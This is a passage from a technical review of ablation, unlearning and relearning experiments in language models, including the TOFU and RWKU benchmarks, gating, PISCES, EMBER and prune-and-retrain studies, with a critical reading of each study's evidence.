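The task was also easy, because Antverg and Belinkov did not hide the words from the model, so it only had to reproduce a word it had already received. Hundreds of coordinates may be unnecessary for copying "makes" but still matter for recalling a fact about Ireland. The experiment shows that zeroing can miss information the model is able to use, but it does not show that half a layer is unused.

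### How damage depends on component, depth and severity

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged models at random instead of targeting particular neurons. Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage. They used five models of about a billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, and damaged one weight matrix in one layer at a time. Each weight in the matrix had a 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent chance of being set to zero, depending on the severity of the damage. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms, such as repetition, missing function words and unclear meaning.

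The seven matrices do different jobs, which explains some of the results. Four belong to the attention block. The query and key matrices decide which earlier words to draw on, and the value and output matrices carry the information across. If the query or key matrix is all zeros, the block gives every available position equal weight. If the value or output matrix is all zeros, the block adds nothing. The other three, called gate, up and down, make up the feed-forward block. Depending on the model, this is SwiGLU or a close variant, and it computes

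output = down × [f(gate × x) · (up × x)]

Setting any one of these three entirely to zero makes the whole output zero, so differences between them can appear only when the damage is partial.

Attention and feed-forward damage produced slightly different mixes of symptoms. Feed-forward damage more often led to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage more often led to malformed words and broken fluency. The average difference was about as large as the effect of one step up the severity scale, and it roughly doubled when the whole matrix was set to zero.

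A separate test damaged the first 13 layers of Gemma 3 1B together and showed that performance can fail abruptly. The table gives the average response length as a percentage of the undamaged model's.

| Matrix | 75% of its weights zeroed | All of its weights zeroed | Same number of weights zeroed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention key | 66% | 11% | 98% |
| Feed-forward gate | 81% | 4% | 97% |
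| Feed-forward up | 149% | 4% | 97% |

Removing three quarters of the gate weights left responses fairly long, but every response had at least one symptom. Removing all of the gate weights reduced responses to punctuation. Removing the same number of weights at random kept the length nearly normal, so the location of the missing weights mattered as well as their number. However, length is a crude measure, and 97 per cent of responses still had symptoms after the random removal.

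The symptoms also depended on the depth of the damaged layer. Problems with grammar and meaning were most common after damage to early layers, while malformed words and false starts peaked around 60 per cent of the way through the model. Beyond about 70 per cent, damage to a single layer had almost no effect. Larger models were harder to disrupt. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing a component from one layer caused no detectable symptoms, so Roll and colleagues had to damage several layers at once to produce any. This fits the weak effect of suppressing grammar neurons in LLaMA-2.

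The symptom counts overstate the damage, because undamaged models had many of the same symptoms. On prompts that asked for a longer answer, the average rate of repetition, stock phrases and off-topic text was 33.4 per cent after damage and 32.3 per cent without it. The labels also depend on the scorer. On a sample of outputs, labels from a second scorer, a Qwen model, matched Gemini's only slightly more often than expected by chance. The contrast between components is better supported than any single symptom, because it also appears in simple text statistics computed without a scoring model.

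### What to put in place of the missing signal

The toy model from the first section shows how much the choice between zero and mean ablation can matter. Neuron 1 has an activation of 2 for the Eiffel Tower prompt and 1 for the Louvre prompt, so its mean is 1.5. Zero ablation lowers the probability of Paris for the Eiffel Tower prompt from 0.98 to 0.50, while mean ablation lowers it only to 0.95.

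Both results are correct. Zero ablation also removes the contribution that the neuron makes equally to both prompts, whereas mean ablation leaves it in place. A researcher looking for neurons specific to one topic will often prefer mean ablation, but it will make an association look unimportant if the prompts used to compute the mean share it.

Roll and colleagues replaced weights, rather than activations, in Gemma 3 1B with either zero or one of three kinds of average. They measured how far each replacement moved the model's next-word probabilities from normal. They also compared how attention and feed-forward damage affected the resulting text.

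| Replacement for the weights | Size relative to the removed weights | Typical gap from zeroing in the disturbance to next-word probabilities | Agreement with zeroing on the attention–feed-forward contrast (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole matrix | 0.002 | 2% | 0.81 |
| Average of each row | 0.025 | 17% | 0.38 |
| Average of each column | 0.049 | 55% | 0.40 |

Replacing weights with zero or with their overall mean gave similar results, as expected, because the average weight was almost zero. Using row or column averages changed the text in noticeably different ways, even though these averages were also small. Zeroing was therefore not the only cause of the disruption, but we can learn little from this check about activations, whose averages can be far from zero.

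A third option is resample ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt. The replacement is a value the component can produce, but it may not fit the rest of the current computation. It also varies with the chosen prompt, so experimenters average the results over several prompts.

### Self-repair

Even a well-chosen replacement can understate a component's role, because later layers react to the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's output with that layer's outputs for 15 other prompts. They calculated how much each layer's output directly added to the predicted word's score before and after the replacement.

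In one example, knocking out the attention block of layer 18 made the attention block of layer 20 contribute more. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the predicted word's score, lowered it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attention block adds 3 to the score, a later one adds 1 and a late feed-forward block subtracts 2, for a total of 2. After the first block is knocked out, the second might add 2 and the feed-forward block might subtract only 1.5. The score would then fall by only 1.5, from 2 to 0.5, even though the missing block had contributed 3.

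Across a large set of factual prompts, the loss after knocking out a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution for most layers and prompts. Without compensation, it should have been at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The model had not learned to compensate from dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so favors networks that work without them. On average, the compensation was only partial. McGrath and colleagues knocked out whole layers, so their results do not show how much of a single neuron's effect other neurons would restore.

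More recent measurements suggest that neighbouring layers react to each other even when no part of the model has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer could instead add something in the same direction, most clearly in early layers.

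This looks like self-repair, but Patrawala and colleagues caution that it may have a separate cause, and that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. They also measured the direction of the next layer's output, not how much of a lost answer the model recovered.

Self-repair cannot explain every knock-out that had no effect. Balogh silenced neurons in the last layer, where no later layer could compensate. Antverg and Belinkov could also zero 200 to 300 coordinates in layer 12 of M-BERT, its last layer, without causing more errors. The model probably held the same information in several places in that layer.

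### What a drop proves and what no drop leaves open

If the right answer becomes less likely after a knock-out, the model needed those neurons for that answer, on those prompts and with the rest of the network unchanged. Researchers also need to knock out a control group of other neurons to show that the choice of neurons mattered, and test other answers to show that the damage was specific. Even then, the neurons may pass on or amplify an answer that the model stores elsewhere.

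A knock-out with no effect proves much less. Suppose two neurons each add 4 to the score for Paris in a model with only two answers. The probability of Paris is 0.9997 with both neurons, 0.98 with only one and 0.5 with neither. Testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, even with no self-repair. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) calls such neurons degenerate. Its search first silences each of a fact's knowledge neurons separately and keeps those whose removal makes little difference. It then silences these in pairs and records the pairs that cause a large drop.

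Testing pairs is manageable when the starting list is short, but it would miss a group of three interchangeable neurons, or a backup neuron that was never on the list. Testing every combination is unrealistic because the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small alone has about 4.7 million pairs of neurons and 4.8 billion groups of three.

One way to choose which components to switch off is to measure how each one affects the model's output. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) does this with attention heads. It switches off each head alone, and a trained classifier scores how closely the resulting text resembles a chosen type of aphasia. It then switches off heads cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring, until the score passes a threshold. Finally, it restores every head it can while keeping the score above the threshold.

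This succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target, while the best method that chose targets from transcripts of human speech succeeded in 10. Each head in the final set matters only because the others are also off. A different set might have done the same damage, so a successful search does not show that only those heads perform the function.

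## Erasure benchmarks: suppressing a whole concept and measuring what is lost

In erasure experiments, researchers try to stop a model from giving correct information about a whole concept, such as a person or a series of novels, without changing anything else it can do. They usually call this unlearning, and its aim is more practical than that of knock-outs. The TOFU and RWKU benchmarks provide shared sets of questions about what the model should forget and what it should retain.

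### TOFU and its invented authors

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. A language model cannot have learned about these invented authors in its original training. GPT-4's first attempts were repetitive, with most birth years in the 1970s and many book titles containing "echoes" or "whispers". Maini and colleagues therefore specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations, along with words for the book titles.

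The experimenter first fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 questions. The main measure of its answers is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. Fine-tuning raised this score from 0.36 to 0.98 for Llama-2-7B. The experimenter then chooses a forget set of 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent of the total). The other authors form the retain set, with 3,960, 3,800 or 3,600 questions. Papers such as *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) also test the model on 100 questions about real authors and 117 about general facts to check for wider damage.

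Inventing the authors makes it possible to train a second model on the retain set alone. This "retain model" shows how a model behaves if it has never seen the forget set. Maini and colleagues compare it with the unlearned model using a truth ratio for each question:

truth ratio = average P(wrong answer) / P(paraphrased right answer)

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. For a question about the genre of the invented author Carmen Montenegro, the right answer is historical fiction and one wrong answer is romance. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training text. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the right one has 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, and the model still favours the right answer even if it no longer writes it.

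The benchmark's "forget quality" is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the two models' truth ratios across the forget set. A value above 0.05 means that the test found no clear difference, which doesn't show that the models behave alike. On the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions, the two cumulative distributions must differ by about 0.30 at some point before the p-value falls below 0.05, compared with about 0.10 for 400 questions. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) runs its adversarial and multilingual tests on this smallest set, so those results depend on questions about two invented authors.

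"Model utility" is the harmonic mean of nine scores, obtained by measuring probability, ROUGE-L recall and a rescaled truth ratio on each of three sets: the retain set, the real authors and the general facts. One low score can pull the harmonic mean down sharply. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods, including gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forget set's answers less likely. On the 1 per cent set, no method reached a p-value of 0.05. On larger sets, the models with high forget quality were unusable, and some unlearned models produced gibberish. The damage was greater on material more similar to the forget set. In one run, scores fell sharply on the retain set, less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts.

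### RWKU and real people

TOFU's facts come from a short round of fine-tuning, so they may be unusually easy to remove. *RWKU* (2024) instead targets what a model already knows about 200 famous people, using 13,131 probes. Experimenters don't fine-tune the model on these facts first because doing so would defeat the purpose, as *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains.

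The probes have three levels: fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions, and adversarial prompts designed to get around a superficial block. Other questions check whether the model still knows facts about closely related people, as it should. General tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, measure overall ability. RWKU also includes membership inference, which uses a model's predictions to guess whether a text was in its training data.

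Experimenters have some freedom in choosing the retain set. *RepSelect* (2026) unlearns the first ten people on the list together and uses passages about the next ten as its retain set, so the two sets match in style. RWKU has no equivalent of TOFU's retain model, because nobody has a copy of the model trained without text about the people being unlearned. A low score on the forget probes therefore shows that the model answers badly, but not how such a model would answer.

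Maini and colleagues also question whether celebrities are a sensible target. A former president appears in so many documents that it is unclear what forgetting him would mean, and they expect real requests to come from private people who appear in only a few. RWKU is therefore a demanding test of removing entrenched knowledge but a less realistic test of privacy requests.

### Trained gates on a frozen model

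In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) keep all of the model's weights fixed and add small networks that damp part of its signal. They use "neuron" for a coordinate of a block's output and "block" for a whole layer, so their neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons inside a feed-forward block.

The first step chooses which coordinates the added networks can damp. For each text in the forget set, Prenkaj and colleagues average the output of each of the last four layers over all tokens. Each coordinate's score is

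score(j) = variance of coordinate j's average value across the forget texts

By default, they keep the top 5 per cent in each layer, which would be 205 coordinates in a vector of 4,096. This takes one pass through the forget texts and no training.

Variance within the forget set is a questionable way to identify the coordinates that mark a topic. A coordinate that is near 5 in every text about a person and near 0 in all other text marks the topic perfectly, but the ranking discards it because it hardly varies within the forget set. A coordinate that varies widely in all text, whether or not the text is about that person, ranks high.

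Prenkaj and colleagues checked for this by also ranking coordinates on 40 retain texts. The two selections shared 27 per cent of their coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B, 38 per cent in DeepSeek 7B, 46 per cent in Phi-3 Mini and 59 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. By chance they would share about 5 per cent. Prenkaj and colleagues conclude that most of the selected coordinates are specific to the forget set, but this is not true of Qwen. The choice of coordinates still matters, because gating the same number of random coordinates left the models' answers close to the originals.

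The second step adds a router, a small two-layer network, to each of the four layers. At every token, it takes the layer's output h and computes

gates = σ(W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

where the function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each gate multiplies one selected coordinate, and all the other coordinates pass through unchanged. The same coordinate can therefore pass almost intact at one word and nearly vanish at the next.

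Training changes only the routers, by minimising

loss = mean gate on forget text + λ × (mean gate on retain text − 1)²

The first term pushes the gates towards 0 on forget text, and the second, weighted by λ, pushes them towards 1 on retain text. If a router could not distinguish the two kinds of text, it would give both the same gate value w, and the loss would be lowest at w = 1 − 1/(2λ), which is 0.5 when λ is 1. On TOFU's 10 per cent set, the gates instead averaged 0.01 to 0.06 on forget text and 0.79 to 0.85 on retain text, depending on the model. The routers had learned to separate the two, but they still damped the selected coordinates by 15 to 21 per cent on retain text, which was supposed to pass unchanged.

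The loss rewards closed gates, on the assumption that closing them removes the topic. It doesn't measure the model's answers, so only the benchmarks can show whether the topic has been removed.

### How well the gates work

The TOFU results show why forgetting and utility have to be read together. On the 10 per cent set in Llama 3.1 8B, the methods NPO and SimNPO, which train the model to assign less probability to the original answers, reached a forgetting score of 0.97 out of 1, but their utility was 0.00, so the model was broken. The gated model had a utility of 0.53.

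Utility can also rise when the model loses many answers it should have kept. On the 1 per cent set, gating the top 5 per cent of coordinates in Llama raised utility from 0.52 to 0.55, but ROUGE-L recall on the retain set fell from 0.98 to 0.59. Utility is a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to low scores. It rose because two of the original model's weakest scores, probability and truth ratio on real authors, improved enough to outweigh the loss.

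Recall on the forget set fell to about 0.02 in Qwen, which suggests disrupted answers more than simple ignorance. Llama-2-7B, though a different model, scored 0.36 on TOFU questions before it had seen any of the invented authors, because a plausible guess shares many words with the right answer. Forget quality was above 0.05 on the 1 per cent set in every model except Llama, but the test has little power with 40 questions.

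Prenkaj and colleagues used the RWKU benchmark to test erasing knowledge of 20 people from Phi-3 Mini. After erasure, recall on adversarial prompts was 0.052, compared with 0.250 for the strongest rival method. Average recall across all three probe levels fell from 0.532 to 0.048. MMLU accuracy also fell, from 0.681 to 0.636, while the rival methods stayed within a percentage point of the original. The gated model also did slightly worse on membership inference.

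Gating fewer coordinates did more damage when Prenkaj and colleagues tuned the method on three other people: Beyoncé, Evel Knievel and Jim Morrison.

| Coordinates gated | Forget score (lower is better) | Utility (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% in each layer | 0.055 | 0.418 |
| Top 1% in each layer | 0.101 | 0.354 |

Their explanation is that a router with fewer gates closes each one more fully. This is plausible because the top 10 per cent includes the top 1 per cent, so a router with the larger set can leave the most influential coordinates partly open. But three people and one model are weak evidence, and the TOFU results are mixed. Cutting the set from the top 5 per cent to the top 1 per cent lowered Phi-3's utility from 0.38 to 0.08 but left Llama's almost unchanged, at 0.55 and 0.56.

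### What remains when the gates come off

Prenkaj and colleagues conclude from the low recall on adversarial prompts that "the knowledge is gone, not merely harder to reach". Their account of the method contradicts this, because every weight of the original model is still there, and they state that deleting the routers restores the original model exactly. Anyone with the model's files could do this without any training.

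For the same text, the layers before the first gate also pass on exactly the same vectors as before, so any information about the person that was present at that depth is still there. Similarly, the toy model produced Paris again once neuron 1 was back on.

Prenkaj and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that hide knowledge by adding text to the prompt, since removing the text restores the original model. They reply that their own routers come with the model and do not depend on the user's input. This makes the block more reliable in use, but the knowledge is still not deleted.

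The experiment does show that the gated model resists these particular prompts. That may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers and lets users see only the text it produces. If the company blocks the wrong thing, it can remove the gates. Training them on RWKU takes about 14 GiB of memory, compared with about 43 GiB for the other methods. But because the gates can be removed, they offer little protection for a model whose weights are public, and it is doubtful that they are an adequate answer to someone who wants their data deleted.

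### Clamping topic features in Gemma 2 9B

In *LLM Neurosurgeon*, Patil, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also intervene while the model runs, but on sparse-autoencoder features. They have a language model write pairs of sentences, one with the topic and one without. They run the pairs through the autoencoder and select the features that are active more often when the topic is present, then hold those features at zero while the model generates text.

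They tried this in Gemma 2 9B on opinions about religion and politics, and reported less bias in the targeted areas with no change to the model's core functions. A second language model judged whether the answers avoided the topic and were coherent. Because this tests avoidance, a model could score well and still retain all the facts and attitudes it had before. As with the gates, removing the clamp restores the original behaviour.

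Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two smaller Gemma models fail questions about hazardous biology. Setting the relevant features to zero was ineffective, and they had to use negative values. This result is compatible with the earlier one, because avoiding an opinion is a different task from failing a factual question. A negative value also counteracts any remaining support for an answer elsewhere in the model, which zeroing leaves untouched.

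### Removing concept directions from feed-forward weights

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) presents PISCES, a method that changes the model's weights directly, so there is no separate part to remove. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to split the value vectors of feed-forward neurons into features, then edits the features tied to the concept.

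First, Gur-Arieh and colleagues look for features that represent the concept. They multiply each feature's direction by the model's output matrix to see which words it raises and lowers most, keep the features dominated by words for the concept, and check the list by hand. Next, they run every value vector through the autoencoder. They select a vector if its activation on a concept feature is at least a fraction τ of the highest activation that any value vector has on that feature. Finally, they replace that activation with

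−μ × the highest activation

where μ sets the strength of the edit. They then rebuild the vector and put it back into the model. They leave the other vectors alone because each reconstruction adds a small error, and many small errors can damage the model.

In an invented example, a value vector consists of 3 units of a "Harry Potter" feature and 2 units of a "school" feature, and the highest Harry Potter activation anywhere is 4. With τ = 0.5, the vector qualifies because 3 is more than 0.5 × 4 = 2. With μ = 1, the edited vector has −4 units of Harry Potter and still has 2 units of school. The neuron, which used to make words such as "Hogwarts" more likely, now makes them less likely. Besides removing the association, the edit can therefore offset support for the concept from attention blocks or from neurons that PISCES missed.

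Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested eleven concepts, including Harry Potter and guns, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Efficacy is how far accuracy falls on open questions about the concept. Specificity is how well the model answers MMLU questions and questions on similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings*. To measure robustness, they trained the edited model on text about the concept, leaving out passages that answered the test questions. The table compares PISCES with two training-based methods. RMU changes the model's internal representation of the text to be forgotten, and ELM trains a small add-on to the weights. All values are percentages of the original model's score.

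| Model and method | Accuracy on the erased concept (lower is better) | Accuracy on similar subjects | MMLU | Accuracy on the concept after further training (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
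| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

PISCES has little or no advantage in efficacy. Llama kept 7.7 per cent of its original accuracy after PISCES and 8.3 per cent after RMU, with margins of error of almost 3 points. The two methods also did about equally well on similar subjects. The clearest difference is in robustness. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a gain of up to 41 per cent in the published version of their paper and up to 38 per cent in the preprint.

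Even so, Llama recovered about two thirds of its original accuracy after PISCES. The extra training text did not contain the answers, so the model must have kept much of what it needed to produce them.

General damage to a model can also lower its score after further training. MEMIT, a method for editing individual facts, brought Gemma's relearned accuracy down to 52.1 per cent, about the same as PISCES, but it also cut the model's MMLU score to 56.9 per cent of the original. The model may therefore have relearned poorly because of that damage.

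PISCES depends on the autoencoder having clear features for the concept. It worked best on subjects such as golf and baseball, where the features matched the concept closely, and less well on uranium. Erasing concepts that needed more features tended to lower the model's MMLU score more, probably because of the extra reconstruction error. PISCES doesn't edit attention blocks, which may store part of the same knowledge.

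Researchers disagree about how deeply PISCES erases a concept. Barez and colleagues contrast it with methods that mainly suppress unwanted outputs, because it changes the weights associated with the concept. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) is less favourable, although Suslik and Geva both worked on PISCES. The paper leaves PISCES out of its main comparison because the method targets what a model writes in open answers and does poorly on multiple-choice tests of erasure. A model that can't write the right answer but can still pick it from a list has kept at least part of the association.

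### Editing the word embeddings

Every token enters the model as a stored vector, its embedding, before any feed-forward block acts on it. The embedding of "Hogwarts" may already share a direction with those of "Harry" and "wand". Editing the feed-forward blocks leaves that link in place, and further training might use it to rebuild the association. Suslik and colleagues think this is one reason erased knowledge returns so easily.

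Their method, EMBER, starts with 300 Wikipedia sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones. It collects the embeddings of all the tokens in these sentences in a matrix and approximates that matrix as a product:

E ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a direction in the embedding space, and Y records how much each token uses each direction. Only 1 per cent of tokens can use any one direction, so each direction tends to represent a small group of related words.

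EMBER then compares how strongly each direction appears in tokens found only in the concept sentences and in tokens found only in the neutral ones. It keeps the directions with a high ratio, and a language model checks that their words fit the concept. For each affected token, the edit is

new embedding = old embedding − δ × the part made of concept directions

With δ = 1, the edit removes exactly the part the calculation found. Higher values of δ often worked better. EMBER changed at most 86 tokens per concept in Gemma and 174 in Llama, less than 0.14 per cent of either vocabulary.

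Suslik and colleagues tested 18 concepts with four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent. EMBER alone cut Llama's accuracy on the concept from 84.4 to 45.8 per cent. Replacing the same tokens' embeddings with an average embedding cut it only to 69.6 per cent, and adding random noise cut it to 76.9 per cent. The direction of the edit therefore mattered as well as the choice of tokens.

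They also combined EMBER with three methods that work on feed-forward blocks: RMU; CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress features tied to the concept; and SNMF, which removes directions found by factorising feed-forward activations. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Concept, multiple choice (lower is better) | Similar subjects, multiple choice | Concept, open questions (lower is better) | Concept, multiple choice, after further training (lower is better) |
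|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4% | 92.4% | 67.1% | – |
| RMU | 22.8% | 78.0% | 4.2% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 81.6% | 8.1% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76.6% | 4.8% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 79.2% | 10.8% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 76.4% | 6.7% | 35% |

RMU alone reduced the model's accuracy to below chance, but further training raised it to 70 per cent. A chance-level score is therefore poor evidence that an association is gone. Adding EMBER barely changed RMU's immediate score but lowered accuracy after further training by 23 points, which supports the idea that embeddings help a model relearn. EMBER had a smaller effect in Gemma, where it lowered accuracy after further training from 56 to 47 per cent for RMU and from 55 to 42 per cent for CRISP.

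The gain was not uniform. Adding EMBER to RMU or CRISP made the model slightly better at answering open questions about the erased concept. Suslik and colleagues had tuned the settings for multiple-choice questions, which may explain part of this.

Editing an embedding affects every sentence that contains the token, so the researchers also tested the edited words in unrelated contexts. After SNMF and EMBER had erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry, but it asked for more context when questioned about the main character of Harry Potter. Answers were worse for words closely tied to an erased concept. With Valentine's Day erased, Llama answered a question about the scent of a rose normally, but its response to a request for a romantic film ended in a repetitive loop. Methods that left the embeddings alone also produced more incoherent answers for closely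 tied words, so EMBER is not the only cause.

The edits can also leave copies of the information behind. Gemma normally uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the next word, but EMBER changes only the input side, because even small edits on the output side badly damaged the model's text. Someone with access to the weights could copy the unedited output matrix back to the input. EMBER works from English text, so words for the same concept in other languages may keep their original embeddings.

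## Prune-and-retrain experiments: how a removed concept comes back

Several of the erasure methods described above lost much of their effect when researchers trained the edited model further. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez deleted the neurons most strongly tied to a concept, retrained the model and looked for where the concept had reappeared. This is the most direct test of ablation followed by training, although the training retaught the old concept rather than a new one.

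### Deleting half the neurons for "location"

Lo and colleagues used three small models: DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. They first fine-tuned each one to find names in text and tag them as persons, locations, organisations or other names. They trained for three epochs, or passes through the training set, which contains about 15,000 English sentences and 7,140 locations.

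They then ranked the neurons for location words by mean difference and set the weights of the top half to zero. Judging by their numbering, these neurons are the 768 coordinates of a word's vector, as in Antverg and Belinkov's study, counted once for the embeddings and once after each of DistilBERT's six layers. That makes 5,376 neurons, of which pruning removed 2,688. They retrained the pruned models on the same tagging task for eight epochs. The whole cycle took about an hour on one graphics card.

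They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's tags that are right) and recall (the share of real names it finds). The table gives F1 for all four kinds of name together.

| Model and neurons deleted | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 epochs of retraining | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, top half for location | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
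| DistilBERT, top half for person | 0.938 | 0.037 | 0.905 | 0.921 |
| DistilGPT2, top half for location | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability after pruning and regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. In one run, F1 for locations alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then recovered to 0.955.

The damage went far beyond locations. DistilBERT's precision fell to 0.019 and its recall to 0.147, so the pruned model must have tagged roughly eight names for every real one. A model that had lost only the ability to recognise places would still have tagged people correctly. Deleting the top half of the neurons for "person" instead caused nearly the same collapse. F1 fell by 95 per cent for locations and by 96 per cent overall, so Lo and colleagues' statement that location names suffered more than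 names in general is true only of recall.

The DistilGPT2 results are harder to reconcile with targeted removal. Deleting random neurons halved the model's F1, while deleting the location neurons lowered it by only 11 per cent. If the ranking had found the neurons the task depends on, random deletion should have done less harm. The model also recovered more slowly after random pruning. Lo and colleagues take this as a sign that models respond to the loss of a concept in a special, more directed way, but a simpler explanation is that random pruning did more damage and left more to repair. They ran this control only on DistilGPT2, so there is no random baseline for the much larger drop in DistilBERT.

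DistilGPT2 also ended above its starting point, at 0.507 compared with 0.434. Three epochs had evidently not trained it fully, so some of the recovery was ordinary learning that would have happened without pruning. To measure how much, Lo and colleagues would have had to train an unpruned copy for the same eight epochs.

### Where the concept reappeared

Lo and colleagues tracked the concept through the model by giving each neuron a saliency score between 0 and 1, based on its rank by mean difference. Because the score is based on rank, about half of all neurons score above 0.5 in any model, even one that has lost the concept entirely. The score can therefore show which layers contain the neurons most sensitive to locations, but not how sensitive those neurons are.

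In DistilBERT, layer 6's share of the neurons above 0.5 fell from 22.1 to 9.0 per cent after pruning and retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 13.5 to 20.1 per cent. Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moved to earlier layers. The paper describes these figures as percentages of each layer's surviving neurons, but they add up to 100 across the layers, so they are easier to read as shares.

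Pruning alone could account for part of this shift, because layer 6 lost the most neurons and so had fewer in which the concept could reappear. If 22.1 per cent of the 2,688 deleted neurons were in layer 6, it kept only about 174 of its 768, while layer 4 kept about 405. But the neurons left in layer 6 became highly sensitive to locations. In a small random sample from the retrained model, saliency was 0.83 for layer 6 and 0.75 for layer 4. The concept probably spread into the middle layers without leaving the late ones.

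The evidence that the concept moved is weaker for the other two models. For DistilGPT2, the paper gives two starting distributions, one with 25.8 per cent of the salient neurons in layer 6 and the other with 7.0 per cent. In GPT-2, the last layer gained the most, with its share of salient neurons rising from 0.8 to 11.2 per cent.

Neuron 4148, in layer 5 of DistilBERT, is the paper's main example of relearning. Before pruning, the five tokens that activated it most were "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining they were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". The neuron had taken on words related to places and still responded to two of its old tokens. Lo and colleagues call this a polysemantic mix of old and new concepts,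 although the original tokens were already mixed and the final five include no place names. Neuron 4983 changed more clearly, from surnames such as "Wilcox" and "Navarro" to "Congo" and "Delhi" within two epochs.

Lo and colleagues suggest that a removed concept returns to neurons "primed" for it because they already handled something similar. To test this, they turned each neuron's top tokens into word vectors and compared the averages before and after retraining. In DistilBERT, neurons that became sensitive to locations tended to have had similar top tokens before retraining. But in DistilGPT2, most neurons kept similar tokens whether or not they became sensitive to locations. When the researchers removed person names from DistilBERT, the concept came back most strongly in layer 6, where the average similarity was only 0.04. They caution against drawing a definite link between this similarity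 and where a concept returns.

During retraining, the model saw all 7,140 labelled locations again in every epoch. A network with enough working neurons can learn to tag places from such data even if nothing of the old concept is left. The recovery therefore proves that a model can relearn a concept after pruning, but not that the concept survived the pruning. The relearning test for PISCES, described in the previous section, was stricter because its training text left out the answers to the test questions.

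The result is also less discouraging for replacing an association than for deleting a concept, because training towards a different answer doesn't keep supplying the old one, whereas this retraining kept supplying the removed concept. The replacement could still fail if someone later trained the model on ordinary text that contained the old association.

### Relearning speed as a measure

A fairer test for a surviving trace compares the edited model with one that never learned the material. If the edited model learns it faster, something useful was left. Psychologists call this difference savings, an idea that goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's work on memory in 1885. As a fraction, it is

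savings = 1 − (steps the edited model needs ÷ steps the other model needs)

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with speech recognition models. They wanted to imitate international adoptees, who lose their first language but can relearn its sounds unusually quickly. They trained a 109-million-parameter model on German speech for 8,400 updates, then switched abruptly to French.

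Within 4,000 updates, the model's accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word had fallen to 25.9 per cent, about the same as when it received shuffled audio. Its French accuracy eventually reached 93.6 per cent, matching the 93.7 per cent of a model trained only on French. The German figure may overstate the loss, because Plantinga and colleagues measured it by connecting the changing encoder, which processes the sound, to the original German decoder, which produces the text. A mismatch between the two would lower the accuracy even if the encoder still held the information.

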